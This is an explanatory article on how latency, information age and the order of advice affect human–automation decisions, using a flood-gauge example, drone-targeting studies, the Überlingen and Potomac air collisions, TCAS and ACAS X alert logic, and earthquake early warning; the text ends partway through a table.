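# Timing and order in human–automation coordination

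## How delay, age and order change the value of advice

Human–automation coordination is the study and design of work that people and automated systems do together. Much of it concerns decision support, which is any automated output meant to help a person decide, such as an alert, forecast, map or recommendation. Correct advice can fail if it arrives too late, as when a flood warning reaches a driver who is already in the water. It can also go out of date, so a road map that was accurate at noon can send people the wrong way at one o'clock. Even when advice is correct, timely and current, its effect depends on whether the person has already looked at the problem.

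These failures have different causes. Latency is the time between an event and the arrival of the automated output about it. Age of information is the time since the newest available measurement was taken. Order is whether the person or the machine judges or acts first. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a message that crosses a network in one second has low latency, but if no other message follows for an hour, the person relying on it ends up with hour-old data.

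### A river gauge and a road

An invented case shows how the times add up. A river gauge measures the water level every 15 minutes, and each report takes 4 minutes to reach the duty officer at an emergency centre. A road downstream floods 60 minutes after the river passes a certain level. The officer needs 10 minutes to decide on a warning, the alert takes 5 minutes to reach people along the road, and they need 25 minutes to leave.

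The 60 minutes are the action window, the period in which a response can still change the outcome. Advice is usable only if everything that has to happen fits inside it:

age of the data + decision time + delivery time + time to act ≤ action window

Deciding, alerting and leaving take 40 minutes together, so the officer can tolerate data up to 20 minutes old.

Data are already 4 minutes old when a report arrives, and they reach 19 minutes by the time the next report replaces them. With an update every T minutes and a delay of D minutes, the data's age ranges from D to D + T and averages D + T/2, which is 11.5 minutes here. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) derives the same range and average for the sensors that feed military command systems.

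The worst time for the river to pass the danger level is just after the gauge has taken a reading, because that reading shows the river below that level. The next reading is the first that can show the rise, and it reaches the officer 19 minutes after the gauge takes it. If it fails to arrive, the officer doesn't learn of the rise for another 15 minutes.

| When the river passes the level | Minutes the rise goes unseen | Deciding, alerting, leaving | Total | Minutes to spare |
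|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a reading | 4 | 40 | 44 | 16 |
| Average | 11.5 | 40 | 51.5 | 8.5 |
| Just after a reading | 19 | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| Just after a reading, next report lost | 34 | 40 | 74 | −14 |

For people on the road, these delays reduce lead time, the time between a warning's arrival and the harm it warns of. They need 25 minutes and get 26 in the worst ordinary case. If one report is lost, they get 11, even though the gauge, the forecast and the officer's judgment are just as good.

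### The age of information

Network engineers write the age of information as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is when the source measured the newest data received so far. Database and web-cache designers worried about outdated copies long before this formula. In *Age of Information*, Yates, Sun and colleagues trace current research on the measure to simulations of cars that broadcast their position and speed to one another for safety. Those simulations led Kaul, Yates and Gruteser to ask, in a 2012 paper, how often a source should send an update.

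To keep a receiver's data fresh, a source should send updates less often than it can. Sending rarely keeps delay low but leaves the receiver with old data, while sending as fast as possible fills the queue, so every update waits behind earlier ones. In the simplest random queue, the data's average age is lowest when updates keep the channel busy about 53% of the time.

Yates and Kaul, in *Real-Time Status Updating*, give a general equation for the average that holds for any system that handles updates in the order they come. With T for the interval between measurements, D for the delay and E for an average, it reads:

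average age = (E[T × D] + E[T²]/2) / E[T]

For the gauge this gives (60 + 112.5)/15, or 11.5 minutes again. The squared term matters most in practice because it makes long gaps raise the average age more than short gaps lower it. If the gauge still reports every 15 minutes on average but alternates between gaps of 5 and 25 minutes, the average age rises to 14.8 minutes and the worst case to 29. Subedi and Shrestha (2026) likewise argue in *Information Latency* that a fixed eight-day satellite revisit can be worth more than irregular visits at the same average rate, since a person who checks at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one.

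Averages also hide lost reports. If one gauge report in twenty goes missing at random, the average age rises only from 11.5 to about 12.3 minutes, but the data, which previously never passed the 20-minute limit, now exceed it nearly 5% of the time. Monzon Baeza found a similar pattern in a simulated port-surveillance system. When the link to its most important sensor worked only 70% of the time, the average age of the evidence behind a decision rose from 4.21 to 4.81 seconds, while the share of decisions that used evidence older than the safety limit rose from 14% to 24%. Monzon Baeza therefore proposes limiting the probability that the evidence behind an alarm exceeds a critical age. This age depends on the threat and is 6.49 seconds for a boat at about 30 knots with a reaction distance of 100 metres, and 20 minutes for the invented road.

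A limit on latency alone would leave out much of what determines a reading's age. Halving the gauge's delay to 2 minutes cuts the worst-case age from 19 minutes to 17, while halving the reporting interval instead cuts it to 11.5. In Monzon Baeza's port, for every sensor, the average wait between measurements contributed between 2.4 and 5.2 times as much age as the transmission chain did.

Checking the display more often does not give an officer fresher information either. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) analyses a system in which updates and decisions both occur at random times, and shows that the average age of the information at the moment of decision does not depend on how often decisions are made.

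Age measures only elapsed time, however, and old data may still be right. Information becomes stale when it is so old that the situation has changed in a way that matters to the decision. How soon that happens depends on what the data describe. Subedi and Shrestha, economists who call age "information latency", consider a decision maker with exact observations and full knowledge of the odds. Uncertainty about the present still grows as the observations age, at first in proportion to their age and faster for more volatile quantities. The uncertainty levels off if the quantity tends to return to a normal level, but otherwise it grows without limit. Yates and colleagues describe unstable systems in which the error grows exponentially. A 19-minute-old reading can be good enough in a dry week but useless during a cloudburst, so a limit on age has to be based on how fast the hazard can change.

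### Why earlier can be worse

Faster warnings have been better in every calculation so far, but one drawback is that they rest on less evidence. A single high reading may mean a rising river or a branch caught against the sensor. If the officer sends the warning at once, it may be a false alarm, an alert for an event that does not happen or does not matter to the person alerted. The officer could wait for a second reading, but that takes 15 minutes, the same delay that a lost report causes. There is time to wait only if the river passed the level within the minute before the first reading. Earthquake and tornado forecasters face the same trade-off between early and certain warnings.

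Confirmation from other sensors also takes time, because the system has to wait for the slowest sensor whose agreement it needs. In Monzon Baeza's port, the average age of the evidence was 0.75 seconds if any one of six sensors could raise the alarm and 7.10 seconds if all six had to agree. The evidence never exceeded the critical age when four sensors had to agree, but it did 14% of the time with five and 62% of the time with six. People who set such rules usually have false alarms in mind and may not notice that they are also choosing how old the evidence will be.

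Early advice can also replace the person's own assessment of the problem. In psychology, anchoring is the influence that the first opinion or number a person sees has on their later judgment. Its practical danger is overreliance, which is following automated advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting advice that is right. Designers can show the AI's opinion before the person forms their own (an AI-first workflow) or only afterwards (a human-first workflow). Researchers have compared the two orders in studies of clinicians.

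*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much people's accuracy depends on whether an AI's advice is right when they have only seconds to decide. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a landscape from a simulated drone. They had about two and a half seconds to mark each object as a target or a non-target, while the colour of a frame around the object showed an AI assistant's verdict. One assistant was fast and less accurate, the other slow and more accurate. When the assistants were right, people were right 87.1% of the time with the fast one and 90.3% with the slow one. When the assistants were wrong, people's accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast one, which is about chance, and 61.1% with the slow one.

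Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to the delay, which let people form a first impression before the wrong answer appeared. That is plausible, but the two assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap is due to timing. The delay was weak protection at best, since people still scored 29 percentage points lower when the slow assistant was wrong than when it was right.

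The researchers also simulated teams by combining individual answers. When the assistant was wrong, eight-person teams with the slow assistant still recovered to 100% accuracy, while those with the fast one stayed at about 74%. Voting corrects errors only if people make different ones, and people who follow the same early cue tend to make the same mistake. No real teams worked together, so the result leaves out any effect of discussion.

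Early access can also shape how people use a system later. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment with teams that used generative AI in creative work, found that earlier access changed how much teams later relied on the assistant and what they asked it to do. A large panel of language-model judges detected the overall effect of AI access on the teams' ideas but missed the effect of its timing. A firm that uses AI to grade its teams' output could therefore fail to notice that it gave them access at the wrong time.

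### Research on time in crisis work

In *Temporality in the Interaction Design of Information Systems for Crisis Management*, Gryszkiewicz (2012) interviewed Swedish crisis managers, most of them in local and regional government, and developed eight design principles. Several concern keeping the age of information visible, by time-stamping it, showing how events may develop and letting users change the time scale. Sweden's national crisis log has separate stamps for when an event happened, when someone entered it and when the entry became visible to others, so readers don't have to guess which time a stamp refers to. Monzon Baeza similarly warns engineers that a stamp applied after processing makes data look newer than they are.

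Another principle is that a system should fit the pace of its users' work. Alerts can pull a crisis manager away from a more urgent task, and slow updates can delay the manager's work. Staff at the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, which runs national crisis systems, objected to the principle that records of past crises should be easy to reach, because old cases might distract people from the current crisis and might no longer apply.

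Gryszkiewicz also describes an evacuation tool that calculates when officials must decide, accounting for daylight and the day of the week because both affect how long people need to leave. The tool applies the timing condition by working back from the deadline. For the flooded road, leaving takes 25 minutes and the alert takes 5, so the officer must decide within 30 minutes of the rise and start deciding within 20.

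In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) reviewed research on human-agent teams and held two workshops with experts. They conclude that existing planning methods handle schedules and task lengths but do not account enough for how time pressure affects people. Under pressure, people decide with less evidence, attend to fewer cues and hold more firmly to their first choice. They may also rely on decision support that no longer matches the situation. They must also keep judging whether more information is worth the wait.

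Neerincx and colleagues offer six guidelines, including forecasts of coming demands, rehearsed routines and regular checks on whether people trust the system too much or too little. The guidelines come from the literature and expert opinion, and the paper contains no test of whether teams that follow them make better decisions. Its most useful point for the cases ahead is that human control depends on how much time people have for an informed judgment as well as on who has the authority to decide. In the flooded road case, the officer's 10 minutes are the easiest part of the total time to cut when a report comes late. With only one minute, the officer is still formally in charge but can do little more than approve whatever the screen shows.

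## The Überlingen collision and when a cockpit alarm should speak

Airline pilots on a collision course may have less than a minute to act, and in that time they can receive instructions from both an air traffic controller and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Every large airliner carries TCAS, which works independently of the controller. It first issues a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is close, so that the crew can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

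On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller and the cockpit alarm had given the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

### The last 50 seconds

Both aircraft were flying level at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, in airspace managed by a control centre in Zurich. The times below come from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a US Federal Aviation Administration case study that draws on the investigators' analysis of flight recorders, radar tracks and radio recordings.

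| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:54 | 38 | Senior pilot of the Tupolev calls "Descend!" |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Resolution advisories: climb for the Tupolev, descend for the DHL jet |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend |
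| 21:35:07 | 25 | Tupolev crew acknowledges the order |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the DHL crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | DHL crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The traffic advisory alerted both crews, but at that point they were only supposed to look outside and prepare. The TCAS display is not precise enough for pilots to choose a direction from it, so the crews had to wait for a resolution advisory, which came 14 seconds later. The controller's order came seven seconds into that wait.

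When TCAS issued its advisory to climb, the controller had already told the Tupolev crew to descend because of crossing traffic, and the senior pilot had called for a descent two seconds before the advisory. The senior pilot was an instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the German accident investigators, the BFU, regarded as the pilot in command. The copilot objected that TCAS was calling for a climb. The senior pilot answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, and the copilot asked, "Descend?"

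The controller repeated the order at 21:35:03, probably because the crew had not acknowledged the first one. The pilots were arguing over which instruction to follow and could easily have heard the repeat as an answer. But the controller did not know they had two instructions. The Zurich screens did not automatically show resolution advisories, so a controller learned of one only when a pilot reported it, and pilots are supposed to fly the manoeuvre first. The DHL crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller had turned to another radar screen to handle an Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen.

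The controller was also wrong about the other aircraft's position. At 21:35:13 he told the Tupolev crew that it was at their two o'clock (ahead and to the right) at 36,000 feet. It was on their left and no longer at that altitude, because it was following a TCAS command.

Either the controller's order to descend or the TCAS instruction to climb could have prevented the collision on its own. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the DHL jet if that jet had stayed level. The Tupolev could also have climbed safely while the DHL crew descended. TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs when the other descends, but the controller's order was not part of that coordination.

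If the order to descend had come 10 or 20 seconds earlier, it might have done no harm, even with the same crew and the same rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the one that gives more separation. If the Tupolev had already been well into its descent, TCAS would probably have instructed it to keep descending and the DHL jet to climb. But two seconds after the senior pilot's decision, the Tupolev had barely moved, so TCAS could not detect that decision from its measurements.

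### Why the crew followed the controller

The sequence looks like a case of anchoring, in which the crew heard the controller's order first and treated the later TCAS advisory as a challenge to it. The cockpit conversation fits that reading, since the senior pilot chose a direction before TCAS gave one, then defended the choice by citing the controller.

But the crew's written procedures would lead to the same behaviour whichever instruction came first. According to the FAA, the Tu-154 manual described controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as "an additional instrument". The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also stressed that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller's instructions. The DHL manual drew on an FAA circular that the investigators considered clear about what pilots had to do. They concluded that both crews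 followed their training.

One accident cannot show how much the order of the instructions added, because nobody can rerun that night with the advisory seven seconds ahead of the controller, the way an anchoring experiment can give half its participants the machine's opinion first. The DHL crew is not a useful comparison, because it had a different manual and no contrary order from the controller. The manual is the better documented of the two explanations. The order of the instructions probably made the manual's effect stronger, since by the time the copilot objected, obeying TCAS meant abandoning a descent that a senior colleague had just called for.

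Rank may have mattered as well. The copilot, who sat in a rear seat and had no assigned duties on the flight, raised the point again five seconds before the collision. Two of the BFU's recommendations asked the Russian aviation authority for more training in how crews work together, according to Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol.

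The order came so late because of conditions in Zurich. Both aircraft had been on the centre's frequency at the same altitude for more than four and a half minutes when the controller acted. Only one controller was working, because management had for years let the second rest when night traffic was light. That controller had to cover two radar screens about ten feet apart and move repeatedly between them because of the Airbus, which nobody had expected.

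Maintenance had also taken the visual alert for converging aircraft and the main telephone line out of service. The backup line had a programming error. An audible alert went off at 21:35:00, 11 seconds after the controller's first order. A controller in nearby Karlsruhe saw the conflict on another screen and rang Zurich three times, but could not get through. Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required controllers to coordinate with Zurich first.

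Johnson puts more weight than the BFU did on how the Swiss organisation prepared for the maintenance. During the upgrade, paper flight strips replaced part of a computer system, and they did not show the conflict between the two flight plans. The organisation had also missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents that resembled the run-up to the collision.

An order from Zurich a few minutes earlier would have separated the aircraft before TCAS was triggered, so the delay was the first failure and arguably the largest. The manual, not the delay, explains why the crew kept descending after the advisory. The controller's order also came seven seconds before the advisory, which helps to explain why the copilot's correct objections had no effect.

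### A rule for conflicting instructions

Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instructions conflict with it. In 2004 the BFU asked that everyone who uses such systems respond to them consistently, and that the manufacturer rewrite its guide.

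US guidance has such a rule. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), crews are to respond to a resolution advisory immediately and manoeuvre as it indicates, whatever the controller has told them. They may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. A controller's clearance therefore takes priority over the initial traffic advisory but not over the later resolution advisory.

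The BFU's main argument for the rule was that crews have little time to act. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when the controller's separation has already failed. A crew that stops to check with the controller or study other instruments may run out of time for the manoeuvre. A fixed rule spares pilots from weighing the advisory against other information, and it applies whether the advisory comes before or after the controller's order.

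Another reason for the rule is that the aircraft coordinate their advisories, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its own. A pilot who overrides an advisory for sensible reasons can still endanger people who follow theirs. The rule therefore works only if every crew has it, and the DHL crew died in the 2002 collision even though it had followed its advisory.

Giving cockpit advisories strict priority means pilots must also follow needless or mistaken ones. The BFU accepts this drawback because a crew cannot reliably tell a needless advisory from a vital one in a few seconds.

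The BFU also wanted TCAS to transmit its advisories to controllers automatically. At Überlingen that might have prevented the repeated order, if the message had appeared within seven seconds and the controller had noticed it at once. It could not have prevented the first order, which the controller gave before TCAS had issued any resolution advisory. The BFU further recommended that radar in en-route airspace update at least every eight seconds, which would limit how old controllers' information could be.

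Because a rule for pilots does not help when one of them breaks it, engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an instruction from descend to climb, or the other way round, but its logic did not allow the reversal this encounter needed. While both aircraft were descending, it told the DHL crew to descend faster and the Tupolev crew to climb faster. Kochenderfer and colleagues judge that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev crew was disobeying and had switched the DHL crew to a climb.

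A later modification dealt with that situation. They thought it did not fix the underlying weakness, because TCAS still based its predictions on one assumed pilot response, although real pilots respond in many ways.

### How TCAS times its alerts

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and measures how long their transponders take to reply, which gives their distance. From the change in distance it works out the closing speed, and from the two together the time left:

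time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 knots would meet in 36 seconds. At 100 knots, they would take three minutes, so time is a better basis for an alert than distance.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when the time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. The projected miss distance must also be small. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes.

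The 35 seconds have to cover the pilot's reaction as well as the manoeuvre. TCAS timing is based on a pilot who does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Reaching that speed takes about 3 seconds and covers 39 feet. The remaining 27 seconds add about 670 feet, for a total of roughly 710. If the command came 15 seconds before the closest approach instead, the pilot would gain only about 210 feet. The DHL crew at Überlingen obeyed the command but took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate, compared with 8 in this calculation.

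These figures support alerting early, but an earlier threshold would also trigger more alerts for aircraft that were going to miss each other anyway. TCAS projects both flight paths as straight lines, so a jet that is about to level off 1,000 feet below another can look like a threat. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, in more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of resolution advisories occurred between aircraft whose pilots were keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by sight. Another 15% occurred in airport traffic patterns and 12% on approaches to parallel runways. Pilots who often receive unnecessary commands may come to distrust them.

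### How ACAS X puts a price on an alert

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped develop TCAS and designed the core of its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). ACAS X compares the expected harm of alerting now with that of staying silent for one more second, instead of using fixed thresholds.

Its designers treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results are uncertain. The model has four parts:

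- a set of states, which here describe the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the advisory in force and the time left
- a set of actions, which are the possible advisories and silence
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another within the next second
- a cost for each undesirable event, large for a collision and small for an alert or a reversal

Dynamic programming solves the model by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. At that moment no decisions remain, and the aircraft are either too close, which carries a large penalty, or far enough apart, which carries none. For each state one second earlier, the computer evaluates every action by adding its immediate penalty to the average penalty of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It records the action with the lowest total, then uses these results to solve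 the second before that, and so on.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, write the step as:

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)

J_k(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds to go. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum means that the system will choose the action a′ with the lowest expected cost when it reaches s′.

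The full problem can have up to 10 million states, yet an ordinary desktop computer solved it in about 10 minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the aircraft's state once a second and looks up the best action in the table, so it doesn't need to do a long calculation during the emergency.

The 2011 version assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to a first alert, so an alert is better than never alerting only if it reduces the risk of a near-collision by at least one percentage point. Reversing a command adds a penalty of 0.01, and commanding a faster climb or descent adds 0.009. In one simulated encounter, the expected penalty was 0.044 for commanding a descent, 0.046 for staying silent and 0.055 for commanding a climb, so the system commanded a descent. The penalty for staying silent was only slightly higher than for a descent because it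 takes into account that the system could still alert a second later.

Suppose, to use rounder numbers, that we assign a harm of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an alert. Relative to a collision, an alert is then one-tenth as harmful as in the published version. It is justified only if it reduces the risk of a collision by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Situation | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value of the alert | Cost of the alert | Better choice |
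|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft will probably miss each other | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| The danger is real and the pilot has time to respond | 1.8 | 180 | 10 | Alert |
| The pilot no longer has time to respond | 0 | 0 | 10 | Stay silent |

The last row explains an odd feature of a simplified model that Kochenderfer and colleagues published as an illustration. With fewer than 5 seconds left, the best action in the model is always to stay silent, however close the aircraft are. The model assumes that every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, so a later alert is penalized but cannot change the flight path.

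Real pilots sometimes react faster, and a late alert might save them. The actual ACAS X model therefore includes a range of response times. In the 2011 version, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so at each one-second step, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. About 60% of pilots respond in less than 5 seconds, while 16% have still done nothing after 10. The slow responses make early alerts more valuable, but the quick ones mean that a late alert is still worth giving.

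One of the 2011 models also allows for pilots who keep following an old instruction after a new one replaces it. If there is a three-in-four chance each second that the pilot keeps following the old instruction, the system must order reversals in more situations to leave time for the change. It also uses the aircraft's measured vertical speed to estimate whether the pilot is obeying. Both features address the kind of failure that occurred at Überlingen, although the paper tests them against an intruder without its own collision avoidance system.

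### The value of waiting

The table above compares alerting now with not alerting. The full method also includes the option of waiting a second and then deciding with better information, just as the duty officer could wait for another reading from the river gauge.

Suppose that an alert counts as a loss of 10 and a collision as a loss of 10,000. If the risk of collision is 2% without an alert and 0.2% with an alert now, alerting now has an expected loss of 30, with 10 from the alert and 20 from the remaining risk. Suppose also that waiting one second has a 70% chance of showing that the aircraft will pass safely and a 30% chance of confirming the danger. If the danger is real, the later alert leaves a risk of 0.8%, so the expected loss is 10 plus 80. The average expected loss from waiting is 30% of 90, or 27, so the system should wait. If the delay left a risk of 1%, the average would be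 33, and the system should alert at once.

The published illustration has a small region of this kind, where both aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude and still have some time left. If the system waits to see which aircraft drifts higher, it may avoid a needless alert or a command it would later have to reverse. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the feature surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

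In simulations, near-collisions were 9.0% as likely with TCAS as with no system, and 4.8% as likely with ACAS X. ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a procedure that the designers had not included in their model. The algorithm calculates the best alert timing for the encounters and penalties that people specify, and experts adjusted the system over six rounds of testing.

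### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet on final approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport, collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). A helicopter at the maximum altitude for its route could pass only about 75 feet below a jet on that approach.

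According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS suppresses these commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground, and the jet was at about 450 feet.

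In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026), the head of the investigation's airplane systems group, describes the limit as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. Early versions of TCAS could not tell whether an aircraft was on the ground, so jets waiting to take off triggered commands in jets coming in to land. Modern transponders transmit that information, but nobody lowered the limit.

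Without a command, the crew had to find the helicopter by eye. The NTSB cites an FAA estimate that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. But the helicopter was hard to tell apart from the city lights behind it for the first 9 seconds after the advisory, which left only 10 seconds. Even pilots who looked in the right place straight away would probably have been too late. The crew began to pull up about 1 second before impact.

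The advisory consisted of the words "Traffic, traffic", without the other aircraft's position. Both pilots were busy with a turn at low altitude, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Investigators interviewed pilots from the airline, and many did not know the altitude below which TCAS stops issuing commands. A pilot who doesn't know this altitude could take the absence of a command to mean that the other aircraft is not a serious threat.

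The radio may also have reassured the jet's crew. A second before the advisory, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and shortly afterwards approved their request to keep clear of it by sight. The jet's crew could hear the controller but not the helicopter's replies, and investigators could not determine whether they were listening.

Warnings to the other people involved also came late or failed to reach them. The controller's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. Nine seconds later the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The helicopter had no TCAS. A traffic application on its pilots' tablets could have produced an alert 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets could not receive its sound, and Army pilots told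 investigators that they did not watch the tablets when flying low on those routes.

### Lower limits and slow adoption

For the NTSB, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times with each of several systems. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issued a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS but still gave no command, because it has the same altitude limits. Allowing commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65% with TCAS and more than 90% with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xr, a draft version for helicopters, cut the risk by more than half with no change to the jet's equipment.

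The simulated pilots obeyed every command, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one. All the runs replayed an encounter that needed an alert, so they cannot show how many needless commands a lower limit would cause. That number could be large around Reagan National, where airplanes and helicopters came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024. A needless command just before landing may also be more disruptive than one at cruising altitude, since it can force the crew to abandon the approach.

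The NTSB's recommendations allow for that uncertainty. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked it to study whether ACAS Xa can safely use lower limits, and to require the change on existing aircraft only if it can. Other recommendations do not depend on that study:

- spoken traffic advisories should give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending
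- cockpit displays should show which way other aircraft are moving
- aircraft in busy airspace should receive the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, and should give pilots audible alerts based on them
- airliners that must carry TCAS should switch to ACAS X, whether they are new or already in service
- helicopters in the busiest airport airspace should carry ACAS Xr once its standard is ready

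In the NTSB's simulation, a display that used those broadcast signals would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds. The first would have announced traffic straight ahead, lower, three miles away and descending. It would have given the crew 40 seconds more than they had and told them where to look, but not what to do.

Adoption of ACAS X has been slow. The standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify for European airspace. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in operation anywhere, although FAA studies suggested that it would improve safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. No ACAS Xa hardware existed for the type of jet that crashed, and the helicopter standard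 was still a draft. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep building existing ones indefinitely, and no US rule required airlines to replace them.

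## Earthquake and tornado warnings

Public warnings involve the same trade-off between speed and certainty as cockpit alarms. Pilots train to obey a resolution advisory, whereas a public warning goes to millions of people who may never have practised a response and may remember that the last alert was a false alarm. They have only seconds to act on an earthquake alert, too little time to check whether it is right, but a tornado warning gives them minutes, and many people spend some of that time looking for confirmation.

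### From the first waves to the alert

An earthquake begins at one point on a fault, and the rupture then spreads along it. P-waves travel fastest and usually do little damage. S-waves follow at about 3.5 kilometres a second and usually bring the strong shaking. An early warning system uses the gap between them:

1. P-waves reach the nearest seismometers, which send their readings to a processing centre.
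2. Computers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, often while the rupture is still growing.
3. They calculate how hard the ground will shake in each area and send alerts where the result exceeds a threshold.
4. The alert reaches phones and machines, and people have until the strong shaking arrives to respond.

If an alert goes out 5 seconds after a shallow earthquake starts, the S-waves have already travelled about 17 kilometres, and the alert reaches everyone within that distance too late. People close to the source, where the shaking is usually worst, get little or no warning.

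Warning time grows with distance from the epicentre. Alex Fozkos of the Alaska Earthquake Center modelled how a proposed Alaskan network would respond to a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. According to SciTechDaily's *Could Alaska's Next Big Earthquake Come With a Life-Saving Countdown?*, people 55 miles from the epicentre would have had about 10 seconds of warning, and people 140 miles away close to 50. Fozkos measured warning time up to the peak of the shaking, which gives longer times than measuring up to the start of strong shaking.

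Sensors closer to the source save time without weakening the evidence. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan laid a network of sensors on the ocean floor that has added about 20 seconds to earthquake warnings, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026).

The second step, estimating the magnitude, is the hardest to speed up. Some seismologists have argued that the first few seconds of P-waves reveal an earthquake's final size, but other studies have found that large and small earthquakes begin alike. Consistent with those findings, Japan's system raised its estimate in 2011 as the rupture grew, instead of predicting the final magnitude of 9.0 from the start.

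### Why a high threshold costs time

In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the longest warning possible if an earthquake's final size is unpredictable. They assumed an ideal system that has no delays and always measures the earthquake's current size correctly. They expressed shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. About 2% of g is light shaking, and about 20% is very strong.

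For a given place and threshold, they first found the smallest earthquake that would typically shake the place that hard. They then worked out how soon the system could recognise an earthquake of that size:

warning time = distance / S-wave speed − time needed to recognise the earthquake

The time a rupture lasts, T, depends on its size:

T = (8.47 × M₀ / (Δσ × β³))^(1/3)

M₀ is the seismic moment, a measure of the earthquake's total size. Δσ is the drop in stress on the fault, which Minson and colleagues set at 5 megapascals, and β is the S-wave speed. Duration grows with the cube root of the moment, so an earthquake two magnitude units larger, with 1,000 times the moment, lasts 10 times as long. They assumed that the system could determine the earthquake's size halfway through, since ruptures tend to grow and fade symmetrically. A rupture that is still gaining strength after 3 seconds will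 probably last at least 6.

The table combines their alert times with S-wave travel times at 3.5 kilometres a second.

| Threshold | Distance | Magnitude needed | Earliest alert | S-waves arrive | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of g | 25 km | 5.0 | 0.5 s | 7 s | about 7 s |
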